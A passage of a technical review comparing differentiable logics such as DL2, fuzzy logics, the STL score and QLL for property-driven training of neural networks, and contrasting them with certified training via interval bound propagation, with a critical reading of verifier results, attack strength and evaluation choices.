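Li and colleagues translate "A or B" into a weighted sum of the two violations. The weights add up to 1, start equal, and change during training along with the network. For violations of 0.2 and 0.9, DL2's product has slopes of 0.9 and 0.2, but equal weights give both a slope of 0.5, which leaves time to learn from the labelled data which option is right for a given image. For "and", the weights move towards the part that fails most. Once the weights have settled, "or" becomes the minimum and "and" the maximum. Li and colleagues also replace the fixed weight λ with one that adapts as the violations shrink.

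Another advantage they claim is that when one formula implies another, the implied formula never has the larger loss. DL2 lacks this property. If A has a loss of 0.5 and B has a loss of 3, DL2 gives "A or B" a loss of 1.5, which is larger than A's even though A implies "A or B". But the theorem behind the claim is false as stated. For example, the formula "(v ≤ 0 or w ≤ 0) and (v ≤ 0 or w ≥ 1)" implies v ≤ 0, since w can't be both at most 0 and at least 1. At v = 10 and w = 0.5, the formula's loss is 0.5, while the loss of v ≤ 0 is 10.

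The method also did better than DL2 on three other tasks. One was to predict distances in graphs whose edges have different lengths. The rules required only that distances be symmetric and that a detour never be shorter. A network that always answers 0 satisfies both, so these rules, unlike those in the 2019 experiment, are easy to satisfy without predicting distances correctly. DL2 raised the mean squared error from 8.9 to 14.2, while Li and colleagues' method lowered it to 7.1.

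Takemura and Inoue independently repeated the 6s task with 10,000 training samples and 5 epochs, averaging ten runs. Li and colleagues' method recognised 0% of the 6s. But Li and colleagues had trained for 60 epochs, and if they used all 60,000 MNIST images, their network processed about 70 times as many examples, counting repeats. The test shows that the method doesn't work with brief training, but it doesn't show whether the method is fragile in other ways.

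Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3% of the 6s. It writes the rules as a matrix, uses Łukasiewicz's "and" to compute whether any rule is broken, and trains the network to make the answer "no". DeepStochLog, an earlier system that combines networks with probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When Takemura and Inoue hid the 9s instead of the 6s, their method scored 65.6% and DeepStochLog scored 96.2%.

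Avoiding vacuous satisfaction doesn't guarantee that a network learns what the rule's author intended. In another of Takemura and Inoue's experiments, the network was trained only on pairs of digits with their sums, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If it classifies every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, both sums are still correct. With four such sums, their method classified 41% of the digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines which digit is a 2, and therefore which are 3 and 4, but accuracy rose only to 68%. It reached 99.5% after two more sums were added, even though these were logically redundant.

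### Scores chosen on the test set, and attacks of unequal strength

The rankings in the 2024 comparison are less certain than they appear, because Flinkow and colleagues used test-set scores to choose which epoch to report. For each logic, they reported the epoch with the highest product of accuracy and constraint security in the last tenth of training, which is the best of five epochs in a 50-epoch run. If the score fluctuated between epochs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five independent values would be about 2.3 points above the average. That is more than the spread among the fuzzy logics on traffic signs, but far too little to explain a rise from 0.02% to 80%. Fischer and colleagues reported the best of the last 25 epochs by a similar product. Choosing the epoch on separate validation images would have avoided the problem.

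The other feature is the attack, which maximises the loss of the logic used to train the network. Networks trained with different logics therefore face different tests, and the test is easier to pass when the logic's loss is flat. The later attacks with the QLL loss on DL2-trained networks showed how large this effect can be.

The class-similarity results show directly that the attack missed violations. For Gödel's logic, 65.1% of the test points passed at a random input, but 86.1% passed under attack. A working attack should find at least as many violations as a single random guess. The random inputs that failed are real violations, so at most 65.1% of the test points satisfy the property, and the attack overstated security by at least 21 percentage points.

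Correcting for this changes the ranking. The paper ranks the logics by accuracy times security, which puts Gödel's logic first with 0.51, ahead of the product logic's residual form with 0.42 and DL2 with 0.40. With its security capped at 65.1%, Gödel's logic scores 0.38 and falls to third. The other two scores may also be too high, since both their attacks and random sampling could have missed violations. A fairer test would attack every network with the losses of all the logics, add the random inputs, and count a test point as secure only if no attack or random input finds a violation.

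## Experiments that measure satisfaction with a formal verifier

The scores under attack in the experiments so far are only upper limits on the share of inputs that satisfy the specification. A formal verifier can often show how far the true share falls below that limit. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* tested its two-layer MNIST network only at random inputs and left evaluation with a verifier to later work. Casadio and colleagues verified their trained networks but used only one differentiable logic, DL2.

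### Perfect security, few proofs

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST in three ways: without a logic, with DL2, and with a fuzzy logic. The network had two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, followed by two fully connected layers with 16 and 10 units. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 of the 10,000 test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The whole run took almost 19 hours.

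The property was strong classification robustness, which here means that the true class must score at least 3 when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. The threshold applies to raw scores because Marabou can't handle probabilities. Flinkow and colleagues had trained larger networks for standard robustness, but considered that property impossible to verify with their tools because it involves two runs of the network. The obstacle lies more in the tools than in the property, since the output f(x₀) for a fixed test image x₀ is just a list of constants, and Casadio and colleagues had already proved standard robustness with Marabou.

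The table gives the number of images for which Marabou proved the property, refuted it, or ran out of time. Marabou checked all three networks at the same five radii. For the two networks trained with a logic, the training radius was 0.4.

| Radius | Ordinary: proved / refuted / timed out | DL2 | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
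| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

At a radius of 0.2, training with a logic raised the number of proofs from 3 to 384 with DL2 and to 368 with the fuzzy logic. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.1% with DL2 and to 94.9% with the fuzzy logic.

The attack found violations far less often than Marabou did. At the training radius of 0.4, both networks had a constraint security of 100%, but Marabou found violations near more than half of the images it checked. The ordinary network had a constraint security of 79.7%, but Marabou refuted the property for all 500 images.

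The ordinary network scored high because the attack missed most of its violations. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the score to the property being easy to satisfy, but that can't be the reason, because the network violated the property near all 500 images.

### How to count a timeout

Flinkow and colleagues report verified satisfaction of 20.5% for DL2 and 9.2% for the fuzzy logic at radius 0.4, counting only the queries that finished. Marabou proved satisfaction for 14.6% of all 500 images with DL2 and 5.4% with the fuzzy logic.

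Leaving out the timeouts amounts to assuming that they would have split between proofs and refutations in the same proportion as the finished queries. There is no good reason to expect that, and the verifier's failures can raise the network's score. If the verifier proved the property for one image and timed out on the other 499, the network would score 100%.

A range is safer to report, with every timeout counted as a violation at the low end and as a proof at the high end. At radius 0.4, the property holds for between 14.6% and 43.4% of images on the DL2 network, and between 5.4% and 46.8% on the fuzzy network. The first range lies entirely inside the second, so the experiment doesn't show which network satisfies the property more often. Marabou proved the property for more images on the DL2 network, but it also refuted it for more. The fuzzy network's main disadvantage was that Marabou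 timed out on it 207 times, compared with 144 for DL2.

Some ways to narrow such a range take little computation. An attack with a different loss may find a violation near an image on which the verifier timed out, which settles that image. Results at other radii also help, because a violation within 0.3 of an image is also within 0.4 of it, and a proof at radius 0.4 also holds at 0.3.

### Meeting the property by raising every score

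The property asks only that the true class score at least 3, so it can hold even when another class scores higher.

A network can exploit this without losing accuracy. Adding 100 to every score, which only requires raising the constants in the output layer, doesn't change the highest-scoring class or the probabilities, so the prediction loss stays the same. But it raises the true class's score far above 3 over the whole region, unless that score was extremely low there. A large enough increase would satisfy the property near every test image, so the small number of proofs at 0.4 doesn't reflect a limit on what the network can represent. Training didn't reach this solution, probably because both losses are flat once the search finds no more violations.

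Flinkow and colleagues suggest also requiring every other class to score below the threshold, which would take ten queries per image instead of one. Comparing the true class with each of the others also removes the loophole, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them. They used such a comparison in their next experiment.

### Seven logics, five networks each

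The experiment in the QLL paper is larger. Flinkow and colleagues compared ordinary training with DL2, four fuzzy logics, the STL score and QLL, though they ran the fuzzy logics on only some properties. For each combination, they trained five networks from different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. They again used small networks, Marabou and a limit of 30 seconds per query, but they counted proofs as a share of all images checked and listed timeouts separately. Nearly all MNIST and Fashion-MNIST averages are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests Marabou checked 100 images per network.

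The experiments used the same settings for every logic. The weight λ changed during training to keep the gradient of the logical loss at half the length of the gradient of the prediction loss. This removes differences in scale between the logics. It also means that QLL and the STL score keep pushing toward a wider margin after the property holds, while a DL2 or fuzzy loss that has gone flat has no gradient to scale.

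The hardest property was classification robustness, which requires the true class to have the highest score. The table gives percentages for MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.2. The two security columns use the same networks but different attacks. The first attack maximises the loss the network was trained with, and the second always maximises the QLL loss.

| Training | Accuracy | Security, own loss | Security, QLL loss | Proved | Timed out |
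|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| Four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6 | 92.3–94.7 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2–0.5 |
| STL score | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

By the first measure, the fuzzy logics look best and QLL looks worst. According to the verifier, however, the fuzzy networks violate the property near almost every image. The attack on them was hardly better than guessing. With Gödel's logic, 95.3% of test points passed at a random input and 94.7% under attack. The QLL attack found violations near more than 99% of the same test points, so a better attack would have exposed the problem without a verifier.

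Even the better attack can miss many violations of other properties. On one rule about photographs of a die, the networks trained with DL2 had 65.0% constraint security against the attack using the QLL loss. Marabou proved that the rule held for 13.5% of the images and timed out on 4.4%, so at most 17.9% satisfied it.

### What lies behind the averages

The DL2 result for MNIST, 10.4 ± 21.6, comes mostly from one network. A share can't be negative, so a standard deviation twice as large as the mean is possible only if one network did far better than the others. With five networks, the two numbers imply that one reached about 49%, close to the QLL average, and the other four averaged less than 1%.

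The number of images Marabou could verify also varied a lot across the five QLL networks. Their results under attack varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4 points, which suggests that the networks were about equally robust but some were harder to verify. More time per query would probably raise the verified share, though not much above 68%, because the attack found violations near the other 32% of the test images.

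Even if every timeout counted as a proof, the average ranking would not reverse, because DL2 would reach 36.8%, below the 46.0% that Marabou proved for QLL. On Fashion-MNIST, QLL reached 23.2 ± 9.6%, and no other logic had any proofs at the training radius.

A wider margin may be one reason why networks trained with QLL are easier to verify. The bounds a verifier computes on the scores are usually loose. Suppose the true class leads by at least 0.2 everywhere in the region, but the verifier's first lower bound on that lead is too low by 1. The verifier has to split ReLUs into cases until the bound is tight enough, and may run out of time. If the true class leads by at least 1.5, the first bound already proves the property.

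### Two figures for the same rule

QLL has its largest lead on the rule that separates clothes from shoes. The QLL paper's introduction reports that QLL networks satisfied this rule for 97.4% of the test images, but its main table gives 87.2%. Both figures are correct because they come from different values of the hardness p.

| Hardness | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
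| 2 | 84.9 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 85.3 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 |

For both this rule and STL, the introduction reports the result at the best setting, which for STL was 28.4%. The main table uses a hardness of 5 throughout. I would treat 87.2% as the fairer headline figure, because the best setting is known only after the test. The choice makes little difference to the comparison with other logics. For DL2, the verifier proved 31.0% and timed out on 36.6%, so DL2 could have reached at most 67.6%.

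The ordinary networks were 87.4% accurate, so QLL's proofs cost two or three points of accuracy.

### A tie, and a result within the noise

The remaining results are less favourable to QLL. The table gives the percentage proved, with the percentage that timed out in brackets. Both QLL and the STL score use a hardness of 5.

| Property and data | Ordinary | DL2 | STL score | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
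| Clothes and shoes, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 (1.8) | 31.0 (36.6) | 25.8 (35.0) | 87.2 (12.0) |
| True class above a threshold, MNIST | 2.0 (14.2) | 24.2 (29.2) | 93.4 (6.6) | 93.4 (6.6) |
| True class above a threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 (0.6) | 15.2 (17.8) | 99.0 (1.0) | 99.0 (1.0) |
| Exactly one of two opposite faces, die | 6.2 (5.6) | 3.2 (6.5) | 10.6 (4.4) | 14.7 (5.9) |
| Not both of two opposite faces, die | 12.4 (5.6) | 13.5 (4.4) | 73.5 (0.9) | 69.7 (2.4) |

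In Flinkow and colleagues' experiments on the threshold property, every reported result is the same for QLL and the STL score. The property is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or", so the two logics give it the same loss and the two sets of results effectively come from one experiment.

The comparison with DL2 is the cleanest in the paper because the two losses differ only in DL2's cut-off at 0. Removing the cut-off raised the proved share from 24.2% to 93.4% on MNIST and from 15.2% to 99.0% on Fashion-MNIST, gains far too large to be noise.

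A network can satisfy "strong classification robustness" by raising every score, and the QLL loss rewards doing so without limit. The Fashion-MNIST results show that the property is weaker than its name suggests. The networks classified 86.7% of the test images correctly, while Marabou proved the property for 99.0% of the images it checked. So for roughly one image in eight, the network satisfied the property and still gave the wrong label.

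The die dataset has only 340 photographs, 68 of them for testing. Each shows three faces, and the network predicts which ones. On the "exactly one" rule, QLL beat ordinary training by 8.5 points, or about six photographs. The standard deviations are 10.3 and 6.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points. The lead is therefore 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. DL2 and all four fuzzy logics did worse than ordinary training, by amounts that could also be chance.

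On the "not both" rule, the STL score is slightly ahead of QLL at a hardness of 5. With each logic at its best setting, the two are about equal, at 82.9% for QLL and 82.4% for the STL score, and both are far above ordinary training. The paper's claim that QLL consistently outperforms every other logic is therefore too strong.

On this rule, the accuracy and all the verification figures for Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's logics are oddly identical to those of ordinary training, down to the standard deviations. The logical loss probably had zero gradient from the start and never changed the weights. The result for Gödel's logic on the "exactly one" rule is also odd. At half the training radius, its proved share is 30.1%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 340 (five runs of 68). Some of the runs may be missing from the average.

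### An earlier test of the same idea

Two months before the QLL paper, slides by Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, reported results for a prototype on the same die rule. The prototype also used a soft "and" and "or", but it scored a ≤ b as ln(1 + e^(a − b)). This is a smooth version of DL2's cut-off, and its slope never reaches zero. QLL later replaced it with the difference a − b.

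| Training | Accuracy | Proved at 4/255 | Proved at 8/255 | Proved at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 82.6 | 51.5 | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| Prototype | 78.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.2 |

At 4/255, the QLL paper's five-seed averages were much lower, at 12.4% for ordinary training, 13.5% for DL2 and 69.7% to 82.9% for QLL. DL2's share was almost three quarters lower, although the rule and the proof radius were the same.

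The slides give one figure per method with no standard deviation, so luck may account for part of the change. The training radius may account for more. The slides list a constraint security of 5.9% for the ordinary network, which is lower than the 20.6% proved at 4/255. This is impossible if both figures refer to the same radius and images, so the attack must have used a larger radius. If training did too, proofs at 4/255 would have been easier to get. A larger training radius would also help explain why the prototype lost almost seven points of accuracy, while QLL lost about one at the same hardness as in the main table.

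### Why QLL did better

Flinkow and colleagues discuss three features that might explain QLL's results: it keeps a slope after the property holds, its "and" and "or" operations approach the plain maximum and minimum, and it has shadow-lifting. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the slope from those of the other two.

The threshold property isolates the effect of the slope, which is large for that property. But the slope can't be the whole explanation, because the STL score also keeps its slope and had no proofs for classification robustness.

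The evidence for shadow-lifting is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper argues that the fuzzy logics did worse because they lack shadow-lifting, and that this confirms Varnai and Dimarogonas's hypothesis. But the product logic has shadow-lifting and did no better than the other fuzzy logics. The STL score also has it, and did no better than the fuzzy logics on classification robustness. On the rule about clothes and shoes, raising QLL's hardness from 5 to 10 hardly changed the result, although at 10 nearly all of the gradient usually comes from the worst part.

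QLL and the STL score both approach the plain maximum of the losses, but in different ways, which may matter. The STL score divides each margin's distance from the smallest margin by the size of the smallest. Suppose the true class leads one competitor by 10 points and another by 11. With ν = 10, the STL score gives the second margin a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for the first. With p = 10, QLL gives it a relative weight of e^(−10), or about 0.00005. So for the same gap between margins, the STL score weights them more evenly as they grow, even at a high setting. On the clothes and shoes rule, the verifier proved 26.6% for the STL score at its highest setting and 88.0% for QLL.

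Training with the plain maximum and no cut-off would test these explanations. This setup differs from QLL only in softness, so a similar result would mean that shadow-lifting contributes little.

### How far the results can be trusted

A verifier's proof doesn't depend on which logic the researchers favour, so these results are harder to bias than scores under attack. Choices made in training could still favour QLL. Using the same settings for every logic is fair only if they suit all the logics equally well. Part of QLL's lead over DL2 may also come from the search for violations, which, unlike the original DL2 system's, did not use the negated property.

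The experiments also lack a control. The ordinary networks had no training against violations of any kind. For classification robustness, QLL with a hardness of 1 is the same as standard adversarial training, but the MNIST results for this property cover only a hardness of 5. They show that QLL beats six other logics, but not whether it beats standard adversarial training, which most researchers would try first.

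Five networks per setting are enough to establish the largest differences between logics, but too few to rank logics that differ by a few points. QLL leads DL2 by 56 points on the clothes and shoes rule, which is more than five standard errors. On MNIST classification robustness, it leads by 36 points, about 2.5 standard errors, and one DL2 network matched the QLL average.

The networks are also very small, and Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as "purely demonstrative". The ranking might change with larger networks, because a verifier's bounds get looser as a network grows and more queries would time out. Even a perfect score would apply only to the regions the verifier checked around the test images, not to the images the network receives in use.

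All these verifier results come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Komendantskaya, for example, co-wrote both the 2021 study by Casadio and colleagues and the QLL paper. A replication by another group that used the original DL2 search and included standard adversarial training as a control would show how much of the lead is due to QLL itself.

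## Comparison with training on proven bounds

Property-driven training lowers the loss at the worst input that a search finds, and that loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the region. Certified training, the main alternative, minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. If the upper bound is low enough, the property holds at every input in the region.

### Pushing a box through a network

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. To add two intervals, add their lower ends and their upper ends. A negative weight swaps the ends, and a ReLU applies to each end separately. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, give the example

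y = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂),

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2. This proves that y is never negative, and here the interval is exact.

The interval that IBP computes is often too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons each compute max(0, x), so both equal x. If the output subtracts one from the other, it is always 0. IBP uses only the fact that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it gives the output the interval from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The output could reach either end only if x were 0 and 1 at once.

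The search that missed a violation in the network g(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x) − 2 started at 0.5 and found only −1. This is a lower bound on the true maximum, which is 1 for x between 0 and 4. On the same interval, the first ReLU is at most 3 and the second at most 1, so IBP gives an upper bound of 2.

The property g ≤ 0 holds for x between 0 and 3, but IBP's upper bound there is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which is too loose to prove it. Splitting the region at x = 1 lets IBP prove the property. On the left part the first ReLU is always 0 and the bound is −1, and on the right part the second ReLU is always 0 and the bound is 0. In verification, this method is called branch and bound.

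### From intervals to a loss

For a classifier, IBP produces an interval for each score. The loss is the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Suppose the true class, class 0, scores between 2 and 4, class 1 between 0 and 1, and class 2 between −1 and 1.5. The worst-case scores are (2, 1, 1.5), and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁰·⁵), or about 0.68. This is below ln 2, so class 0 has the highest score throughout the region.

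*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) minimises a weighted sum of the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss. Training starts with only the ordinary loss and a radius of 0, then gradually shifts weight to the worst-case loss as the radius grows.

### Why a loose bound can train better

Training with tighter bounds than IBP can give worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound and measured the share of images proved robust at a radius of 0.3. On an ordinarily trained network, IBP was the loosest bound and CROWN the tightest, but training with IBP gave the highest share, 86.8%, compared with 70.2% for CROWN.

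One explanation Jovanović and colleagues give for why training with tighter bounds can do worse is that some of these bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and it chooses the lower line by comparing the two ends of the input interval. If the input lies between −1 and 0.99, the lower line is constant at 0. If a small weight change moves the upper end to 1.01, the lower line becomes the input itself, which is −1 at the left end. The bound can therefore drop by 1 after a tiny weight change, and the gradient does not reflect this drop. IBP's bounds change continuously. Jovanović and colleagues also found that tighter bounds tend to depend on the weights in a more complicated way. They proved that with a perfect optimiser a strictly tighter bound could never do worse, so the problem is with gradient descent.

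Training also tightens IBP's bounds. In the example with two equal neurons, suppose the output adds them with weights w and −w. The output is 0 for every w, but its interval runs from −w to w, so reducing w towards 0 tightens the bound without changing the output. Training for tighter bounds also shrinks weights that the network needs to distinguish classes, which helps explain why IBP-trained networks lose accuracy on ordinary images.

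### Mixing attack losses with bound losses

Recent methods train on values between the two bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes losses that equal the attack loss when a weight α is 0, equal the bound loss when α is 1, and rise continuously in between. For g on the region from 0 to 4, the mixture (1 − α) × (−1) + α × 2 equals the true maximum of 1 when α = 2/3. In practice nobody knows the right α, so researchers tune it.

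- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss.
- CC-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), averages the differences between scores instead and then computes the loss.
- SABR runs IBP on a small box around the input that the attack found.
- AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first trains a teacher network against attacks. A second network then learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, with an IBP loss added.

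A low mixed loss does not prove that the network meets its specification, because the mixed loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Methods that train on a mixed loss therefore rely on a branch-and-bound verifier after training.

A small share of IBP is enough to change what a verifier can prove. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, accuracy on clean images rose, while the share of images proved robust rose at first and then dropped sharply. De Palma also trained a network using an attack-trained teacher. On the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved this network robust on 64.4% of images and its teacher on 1.2%. But the teacher withstood attacks on slightly more of the full test set, 73.3% against 70.7%.

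### Verified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers in this field report certified accuracy, another name for verified satisfaction of classification robustness. The results below are for CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, except those for SortNet, whose special architecture limits how fast its outputs can change. The IBP and SABR figures at the larger MNIST radius and on CIFAR-10 come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which used an automatic search for good training settings.

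| Data and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | Mao and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Attacks only | 99.43% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
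| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Attacks only | 88.67% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
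| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, plain IBP with good settings matches the newest method. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw between repeated runs, so IBP and AD-CERT also tie on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255 the mixed losses are clearly better, by about 9 points. All of these methods reduce accuracy compared with ordinary training, which reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture.

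The figures somewhat overstate performance because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning settings on the test set. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results got worse, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

### Why these figures do not rank the two approaches

QLL, the best differentiable logic in the experiments of Flinkow and colleagues, reached a verified satisfaction of 46.0% on MNIST at a radius of 0.2. Certified training reached 94% at the harder radius of 0.3 in the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues. But the experiments differ in much more than the training loss. Flinkow and colleagues used much smaller networks, a single group of settings and a limit of 30 seconds per query. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings per method and gave α,β-CROWN 300 seconds per image on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.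 A larger network can fit the task better but is harder to verify, so it is unclear whether the difference in network size widened or narrowed the gap.

Other differentiable-logic results concern different properties. In the 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 to train a network to keep each output on MNIST from changing by more than 0.05 at a radius of 0.3, and reported a constraint security of 92.4%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 94% because it measures the stability of outputs instead of correct labels, and they tested it only with an attack.

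The rows marked "attacks only" come closer to a direct comparison, because standard adversarial training uses the same loss as QLL with a hardness of 1. At a radius of 0.3, Mao and colleagues' network withstood attacks on 93.8% of MNIST images, about as many as the IBP networks did, but the verifier proved robustness for none of them.

The figure of about 0% is weakly supported, though, because Mao and colleagues checked only the first ten images, for up to 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that could prove 20% of all images would still fail on all ten in a random sample about one time in nine. De Palma's sample of 500 supports the low figure for CIFAR-10, but on the 200-class photograph dataset, where Mao and colleagues also report about 0%, it gave 17.4% for an attack-trained network. Attack training clearly leaves most of CNN7's robustness unproved at the CIFAR-10 radii. These experiments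 don't test whether a higher hardness, or a property with more structure, would change that on a network of this size.

### Evaluating a logical loss on bounds

The IBP loss for classifiers is the QLL loss with p = 1 and each comparison replaced by its upper bound. The same substitution works for other formulas, as long as raising the loss of a part never lowers the loss of the whole. Flinkow and colleagues note that QLL's "and" and "or" are strictly monotone, and DL2's sum and product are monotone too.

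Take the score intervals from before, in which class 0 scores at least 2, class 1 at most 1 and class 2 at most 1.5. In QLL, "s₁ ≤ s₀" has a loss of at most 1 − 2 = −1 and "s₂ ≤ s₀" a loss of at most −0.5. With p = 5, their "and" is at most

(1/5) ln(e⁻⁵ + e⁻²·⁵),

or about −0.48, at every input in the region. A bound below 0 proves both comparisons. In DL2 the bound is 0 + 0 = 0, which also proves them. DL2's flat zero, which stops a search from finding violations, does no harm here, because a bound of 0 means that nothing remains to be proved.

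Suppose the two losses in an "or" are at most 0.5 and −0.5. DL2 gives a bound of 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is enough to prove the "or". QLL with p = 5 gives about −0.50, which is also enough because a two-part "or" needs a value below −0.14 at this p.

Bounds on an "or" can be very loose when different parts hold for different inputs. For example, "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0" is always true, but for x between −1 and 1 each part can fail by up to 1, so the minimum of the two bounds is 1. Splitting the region at 0 fixes this, since one part then holds throughout each half. A "not" swaps upper and lower bounds, so the program must track both. For instance, the upper bound of QLL's implication b − a needs the upper bound of b and the lower bound of a.

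The STL score of Varnai and Dimarogonas is not monotone. In the earlier example, its loss was 1.66 when class 2 scored 1.24 and 1.91 when class 2 scored −3. If class 2 can score anything between those values, substituting its highest score gives a loss of 1.66, which is too low to be an upper bound. The loss would still have the right sign, because the sign depends only on the smallest margin.

The traditional score, with its plain minimum and maximum, does not have this problem. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) computes it on intervals, for monitoring and controlling systems with uncertain measurements, and reports that this takes about twice as much computation as the ordinary score. The robot near the wall had a smallest margin of −0.5 metres. If its sensor can be off by 0.6 metres, the score for "always clear of the wall" lies between −1.1 and 0.1.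 *pacSTL* (2025) treats an interval that contains both positive and negative values as a third truth value, neither true nor false.

Some useful losses are not monotone in the outputs but are still easy to bound. De Palma bounds the squared distance between a network's internal values and its teacher's by checking both endpoints of each interval, since the point in an interval farthest from a fixed number is always an endpoint. The same method would give a bound for standard robustness, because f(x₀) is fixed.

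### A stable controller

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, applied the idea to a property with an "if", an "and" and a large input region. They trained a controller to return a system, such as a hovering drone, to a resting state. A second network, V, gives each state an energy-like value, which is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. The property requires that for every state x in a box, if V(x) < ρ, then at the next state x′, V has fallen by at least a fixed fraction κ and x′ is still in the box. If this holds, every trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V(x) < ρ, called the region of attraction, converges to the resting state.

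Their loss at a state x is

min(ρ − V(x), max(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0) + the amount by which x′ leaves the box).

This treats the implication as "not A or B". It uses a minimum for "or", as in the traditional STL score, and a sum of violations for "and", as in DL2. It is built like a differentiable logic, though Shi and colleagues don't present it as one. Training minimises a certified upper bound on the loss plus the loss at a state that PGD finds. After each pass through the data, the method splits every box whose bound is still positive. The bounds come from linear bound propagation, the family of methods that includes CROWN.

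The minimum invites vacuous satisfaction. With ρ = 1, a state with V(x) = 0.95 that breaks the energy condition by 0.2 has a loss of 0.05. Training can remove this loss by raising V(x) to 1, which puts the state outside the region of attraction. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when too few random states satisfy V(x) < ρ. (The printed penalty contains V(x) + ρ − ε, which would penalise nearly every state. Their description implies V(x) − ρ + ε.)

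For a two-dimensional drone model with six state variables, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for a method that trains on violating states found by a search, as property-driven training does. The region of attraction was also 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller receives only some measurements, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9 and the region was 164 times as large. The verifier proved the property for every trained system.

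Part of the speed comes from giving the verifier the boxes from training. Without them, verification of the harder version had not finished after 12 hours. The comparison changes the splitting and the penalty as well as the bounds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds.

The drone's region of attraction is still small, filling about 1% of the box in the first version and 0.1% in the second, so for nearly all states the rule holds because its premise is false. For a pendulum with a strong motor, the region fills 88% of the box.

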